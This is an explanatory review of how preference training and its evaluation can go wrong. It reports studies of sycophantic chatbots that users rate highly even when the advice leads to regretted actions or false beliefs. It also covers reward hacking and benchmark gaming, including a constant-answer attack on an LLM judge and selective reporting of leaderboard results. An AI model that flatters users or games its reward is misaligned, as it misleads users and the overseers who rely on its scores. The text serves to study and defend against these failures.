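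The study created its personas with prompts, so it cannot show what training on approval would do. But its results suggest that such training would reward a policy that began like the objective persona for becoming more like the baseline, and would give it little further reward for becoming extremely sycophantic.

People changed their opinions in 36–39% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, though the evidence for an overall effect of persona was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Becoming less certain about a contested question may be a sensible response to a good objection, but people may not see it as a reason to rate the assistant highly.

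In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, asked one of the personas for feedback and revised their drafts. Another model graded the emails from 0 to 5. The emails improved by an average of 0.30 points, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the objective persona and the baseline runs from −0.13 to +0.18, so an effect about half as large as the average improvement remains possible. The objective persona led people to add about 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words did not detectably improve quality. Greater reliability under pressure did not make the assistant measurably more useful for this fairly easy task.

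Naveed and Fain could not separate agreement from tone, because their prompts changed both. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Two of their three experiments had appeared in a 2025 preprint under the same title. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the community, in a warm or a neutral tone. The second experiment, with 801 people, varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI.

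In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the supportive replies changed each outcome, on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
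| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A warm tone did not significantly affect perceived quality or the intention to return, so people were responding mainly to the support itself. This makes tone a less likely explanation for Naveed and Fain's result, although a friendly style is not quite the same as tactful disagreement.

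The experiments compared support only with disapproval, so they do not show whether people prefer support to balanced advice. In the live chats, GPT-4o was also told what verdict to give before it knew anything about the conflict. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, and the critical model gave them the worse advice. The first two experiments provide clearer evidence that people prefer worse answers, because the researchers chose disputes in which the community had already judged the poster to be at fault.

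Participants often described the supportive model as objective, fair or honest. Some may therefore have mistaken its agreement for an impartial opinion, rather than choosing comfort over accuracy. If so, they approved partly because they could not judge the answer.

Users also differ in what they want. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found constant praise irritating, and some proposed deliberately bad ideas to see if the model would object. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and found it helpful. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, but their comments show how a single approval rate can hide opposite preferences. A supportive reply may be right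 for someone who wants comfort, provided it does not endorse a false belief or a harmful plan.

### When the harm comes after the rating

A user can accurately judge a reply as pleasant, clear and easy to act on, then regret acting on it. Cheng and colleagues found early signs of such harm. After the supportive replies, people were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and 50% apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% after the critical replies. Any damage to a relationship would come after the rating had entered the training data. But the researchers measured intentions immediately after a single exchange and did not follow the relationships over time.

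In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Examples include confirming a conspiracy theory, declaring that someone's partner is "toxic", and writing every message in a romantic exchange for the user to send. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

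To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, collected between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds than to rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it did not arise simply because people rate personal advice more generously than, say, programming help.

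The ratings were different in some of the conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already. When users had acted on the model's advice against their own values, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote, then returned to say that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". When users had adopted a false belief, the share was still above average. People who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to complain, so their approval reflects an inability to recognise the error as well as a delay in its consequences.

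The low ratings for regretted actions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the classifier often relied partly on regret to flag these conversations. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Most users don't rate anything. A risk of harm also doesn't prove that a reply was bad. The study shows that potentially harmful conversations can be popular, but not that users liked them because of the harmful part.

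The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies, as users had. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among them. Increasing the number of answers to select from did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The reward model neither favoured these replies as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest nor discouraged them. The automated grader was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

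Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that developers offer an optional mode that rewards later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a user's goals. Such outcomes are much harder to learn from than a thumbs-up. Suppose a user talks to a chatbot over several evenings about a quarrel with a friend, and the two make up two weeks later. The developer would have to follow up to find this out, then decide which of perhaps fifty replies had helped, if any. PPO's value network has an easier version of this problem, because the score arrives as soon as the answer ends and depends only on the text.

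## Win rates on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, and the design of a better test

Many comparisons of training methods rely on one of two public measures, AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval reports a win rate judged by a language model, and Chatbot Arena rates models using votes by visitors to its website. Both are useful for rough comparisons, but a developer can raise either score without making the model more helpful.

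### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed prompts that resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, reading the two answers in random order and giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model identical to the baseline scores 50%.

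The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, changed the scores of several models just by asking them for more or less detail. They also introduced a correction, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{tested model wins}) = \sigma\Big(a + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + d_x\Big)$$

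Here $a$ is the general difference in quality between the two models, $\Delta$ is how much longer the tested model's answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. If $a$ is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.5, $d_x$ is 0 and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the predicted win rate is 64% before the correction and 55% after it.

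| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction worked much better for GPT-4 Turbo than for the other two models. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from a request for detail, compared with 15 before the correction. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be more useful, but the regression cannot separate useful detail from padding.

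Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was borderline (p = 0.07). A high correlation across models of very different quality is also weak evidence that a two-point gain from a new training method is real.

The judge also has weaknesses unrelated to length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, where the best verified model at the time had 57.5%, and it scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard. This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same answer, but anyone who read a few of the outputs would have seen the problem immediately.

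### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one rating for each model instead of one reward for each answer. On the Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

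$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. The ratings allow comparisons between models that have never met, provided that they have opponents in common. Some pairs meet more often than others, so the calculation gives each vote a weight inversely proportional to how often the site shows that pair.

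Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements. Users bring their own questions, so developers cannot train on a fixed list of test prompts. But users vote for the answers they like, which are not always accurate or safe. Ivison and colleagues found that training on Arena votes made their models less safe.

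### Private testing and the Arena's reply

Some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings is usually too high. If the versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of $s$, the highest of 10 ratings will be about $1.5s$ too high on average, and the highest of 27 about $2s$.

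To test this, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But choosing the highest score exploits this uncertainty, and with margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would look about 21 points better than it was.

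The two sides disagreed about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on the assumed variation between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each gives 14 points, so LMArena's estimate is plausible for that many votes.

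New votes remove the luck, but they do not correct for a model tailored to Arena visitors. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta's listed version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show how much a model's rating from human votes would rise.

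### Where the two measures stand in 2026

Chatbot Arena is now a company called Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The company has added measures of factual accuracy and of how well models work as agents. In October it released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). More specialised arenas have also appeared. *DSArena* (2026) collects votes on complete data analyses and describes earlier arenas for code completion and scientific questions.

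Arena's April 2026 rules still allow developers to test several private versions of a model. If a model received its votes before release, its score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck from a published rating, though developers can still release whichever version visitors liked best.

Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods, including in the 2026 test of constrained preference optimisation, but AlpacaEval's baseline model dates from November 2023. Online DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against that baseline to 83.1%, so a strong current model would have little room to improve its score.

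People's standards have also risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and the rise remained after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

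Across all of Chatbot Arena, 19.4% of votes called both answers bad in May 2023 and 20.6% did in August 2024. Yet the models had improved, and an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023. A developer who tracked only the share of unacceptable answers would have seen no progress. To avoid this problem, people should judge the old and new versions of a model during the same period.

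### A test with a control model

Developers can get better evidence by running their own test with three models: the policy before training, the policy after training, and a control. The control trains on the same prompts and answers for the same number of updates, but without the preference labels. It could imitate one answer picked at random from each preference pair. A stricter control would use the same algorithm as the trained policy, but with the chosen answer in each pair assigned at random.

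The imitation control matters because training on the answers in a preference dataset can improve a model even without the preference labels, particularly if a stronger model wrote the answers. Suppose the trained policy beats the starting model in 60% of comparisons and the control beats the starting model in 56%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the trained policy should beat the control only about 54% of the time. Most of the improvement over the starting model would then have come from imitating the answers, and the rest from the labels. Judges should also compare the trained policy with the control directly, because real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

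The prompts should come from people whose conversations the developers did not use in training, since one person often asks similar questions. The raters should also be new, like InstructGPT's second group of labellers, and ideally they should be people who would use the answers. They should not know which model produced each answer. Each pair should appear in both orders, to different raters, so that a habit of choosing the first answer cancels out.

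To account for length, the test needs to report both a raw win rate and one adjusted using the method Dubois and colleagues propose. If the trained policy wins 60% of comparisons before the adjustment and 51% after it, its advantage comes mainly from longer answers or from something correlated with length. Raters can then judge whether the extra text was useful.

### How many comparisons the test needs

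If the two models are equally good, each should win half of the comparisons. To detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% power and a significance threshold of 5%, the number of independent comparisons needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
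| 60% | 190 |

These numbers exclude ties. If raters call 30% of the pairs a tie, the test needs about 1,120 pairs to produce 780 decisive votes. Comparing the two models through a shared baseline takes even more judgements. Each model would need about 1,570 independent comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate against the baseline from a 50% one.

Repeated judgements from one rater are not independent, because some people consistently prefer, for example, the more formal model. The sample must therefore grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, as it must for repeated prompts from one user in Meta's heart-reaction test. With $m = 20$ judgements per rater and a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ between them, the factor is 1.95, and the test needs about 1,520 comparisons from 76 raters.

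Repeated prompts cause a similar problem, and hiring more raters cannot fully solve it. Suppose there are only 100 prompts, and two judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. However many people judge it, each prompt provides no more information than $1/0.2 = 5$ independent comparisons. The whole test therefore provides at most as much information as 500 independent comparisons, too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably. That would take at least 156 prompts, and more in practice, because this minimum assumes an unlimited number of raters.

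Developers should choose which version of the trained policy to test before they collect these judgements. If they test ten versions with 780 comparisons each and report the best, it will win about 52.8% of its comparisons on average even if none is better than the starting model. Singh and colleagues identified the same selection effect on the Arena. Developers can avoid it by using a separate set of prompts to choose the version.

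### Errors, flattery and later outcomes

A win rate can rise because raters accept more convincing mistakes, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Some prompts should therefore have answers that developers can check, such as mathematics problems, programs with hidden tests, or questions about a document. Raters judge the model's answers without seeing the solutions. Developers can then calculate separately how often raters approve of correct and wrong answers. If approval rises only for wrong answers, training has made the model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

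The checkable part also needs enough questions to detect small changes in accuracy. If a model answers about 80% of 500 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 points either way. Developers could then say that accuracy "did not change significantly" when it had fallen by several points, so they should report the range of changes that fits the data.

A test for sycophancy can ask each factual question in two forms, one neutral and one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It should also include conversations in which the user corrects the model's mistake, because otherwise a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Similarly, a policy can reduce its harmful answers by refusing almost everything, so the test should include both dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

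Some effects appear only after people act on an answer. To measure them, developers can randomly assign users to the old or the new model and decide in advance what to check later. For a coding assistant, this could be whether the code is still in use after a month and how many bugs it caused. For personal advice, it could be whether, two weeks later, users regret what they did. The follow-up should include everyone in both groups, whether or not they rated an answer. If more people fail to reply in one group than in the other, the comparison may be biased.

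### Comparing algorithms on equal terms

The same test can compare DPO with PPO or an instruction-based method, but only if the methods have similar resources. Data is the easiest to match. The reward model for PPO should learn from the same preference pairs as DPO, and an instruction-based method should receive the same judgements as text. Any extra prompts that PPO uses count as data, even if nobody has labelled the answers.

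Computation should include training the reward model, generating fresh answers and trying different settings. Xu and colleagues showed how much PPO depends on its settings, so it is unfair to compare a well-tuned DPO run with a single PPO run. It may be impossible to match data and computation at once, because offline DPO can finish its useful training long before online PPO does, and further passes may make it worse. Developers can then report one comparison with the same labels, which matters more to teams that pay for human judgements, and another with the same amount of computation, which matters more to teams that are short of chips.

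DPO and PPO also move different distances from the reference policy, even when $\beta$ is set to 0.1 for both, because DPO does not directly limit drift during training. Developers should save several versions from each run, use newly generated answers from each version to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy, and compare win rates at similar divergences. They should also compare the best version of each method, since one may keep improving at a divergence where the other has started to get worse. Repeating the training runs for each method would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

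### Why training statistics are not evidence of improvement

Developers training a model with DPO can see the loss fall without collecting new judgements, but the loss is calculated only on the answers in the dataset. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Well-known models trained on preferences, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common datasets.

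In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. When the held-out loss reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order.

The reason, which also motivated constrained preference optimisation, is that DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference policy. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the reference policy is to give the rejected answer than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss is at or below

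$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the limit is 0.127. For two answers of 100 tokens, $c = 20$ means each token of the rejected answer is on average only about 22% more likely than each token of the preferred one. The loss starts at 0.693, so it could fall by more than half, to 0.3, and the policy would still favour the rejected answer.

The accuracy that developers usually monitor during DPO training instead counts a pair as correct if the chosen answer has gained more probability than the rejected one relative to the reference policy. In the example, the pair would count as correct once the loss fell below 0.693.

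Higher ranking accuracy would not prove that the model writes better answers either. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rates judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in DPO training, but as the policy moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so it did not reveal the drop in win rate. They studied this on only one dataset, but Tang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ranking fixed pairs and writing good answers.

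A rising reward-model score may indicate reward hacking, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Scoring the answers with a second reward model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same people's comparisons, both may score long or flattering answers too highly. The loss and the reward are more useful for finding faults, since training has usually gone wrong if the loss does not fall or the reward does not rise.
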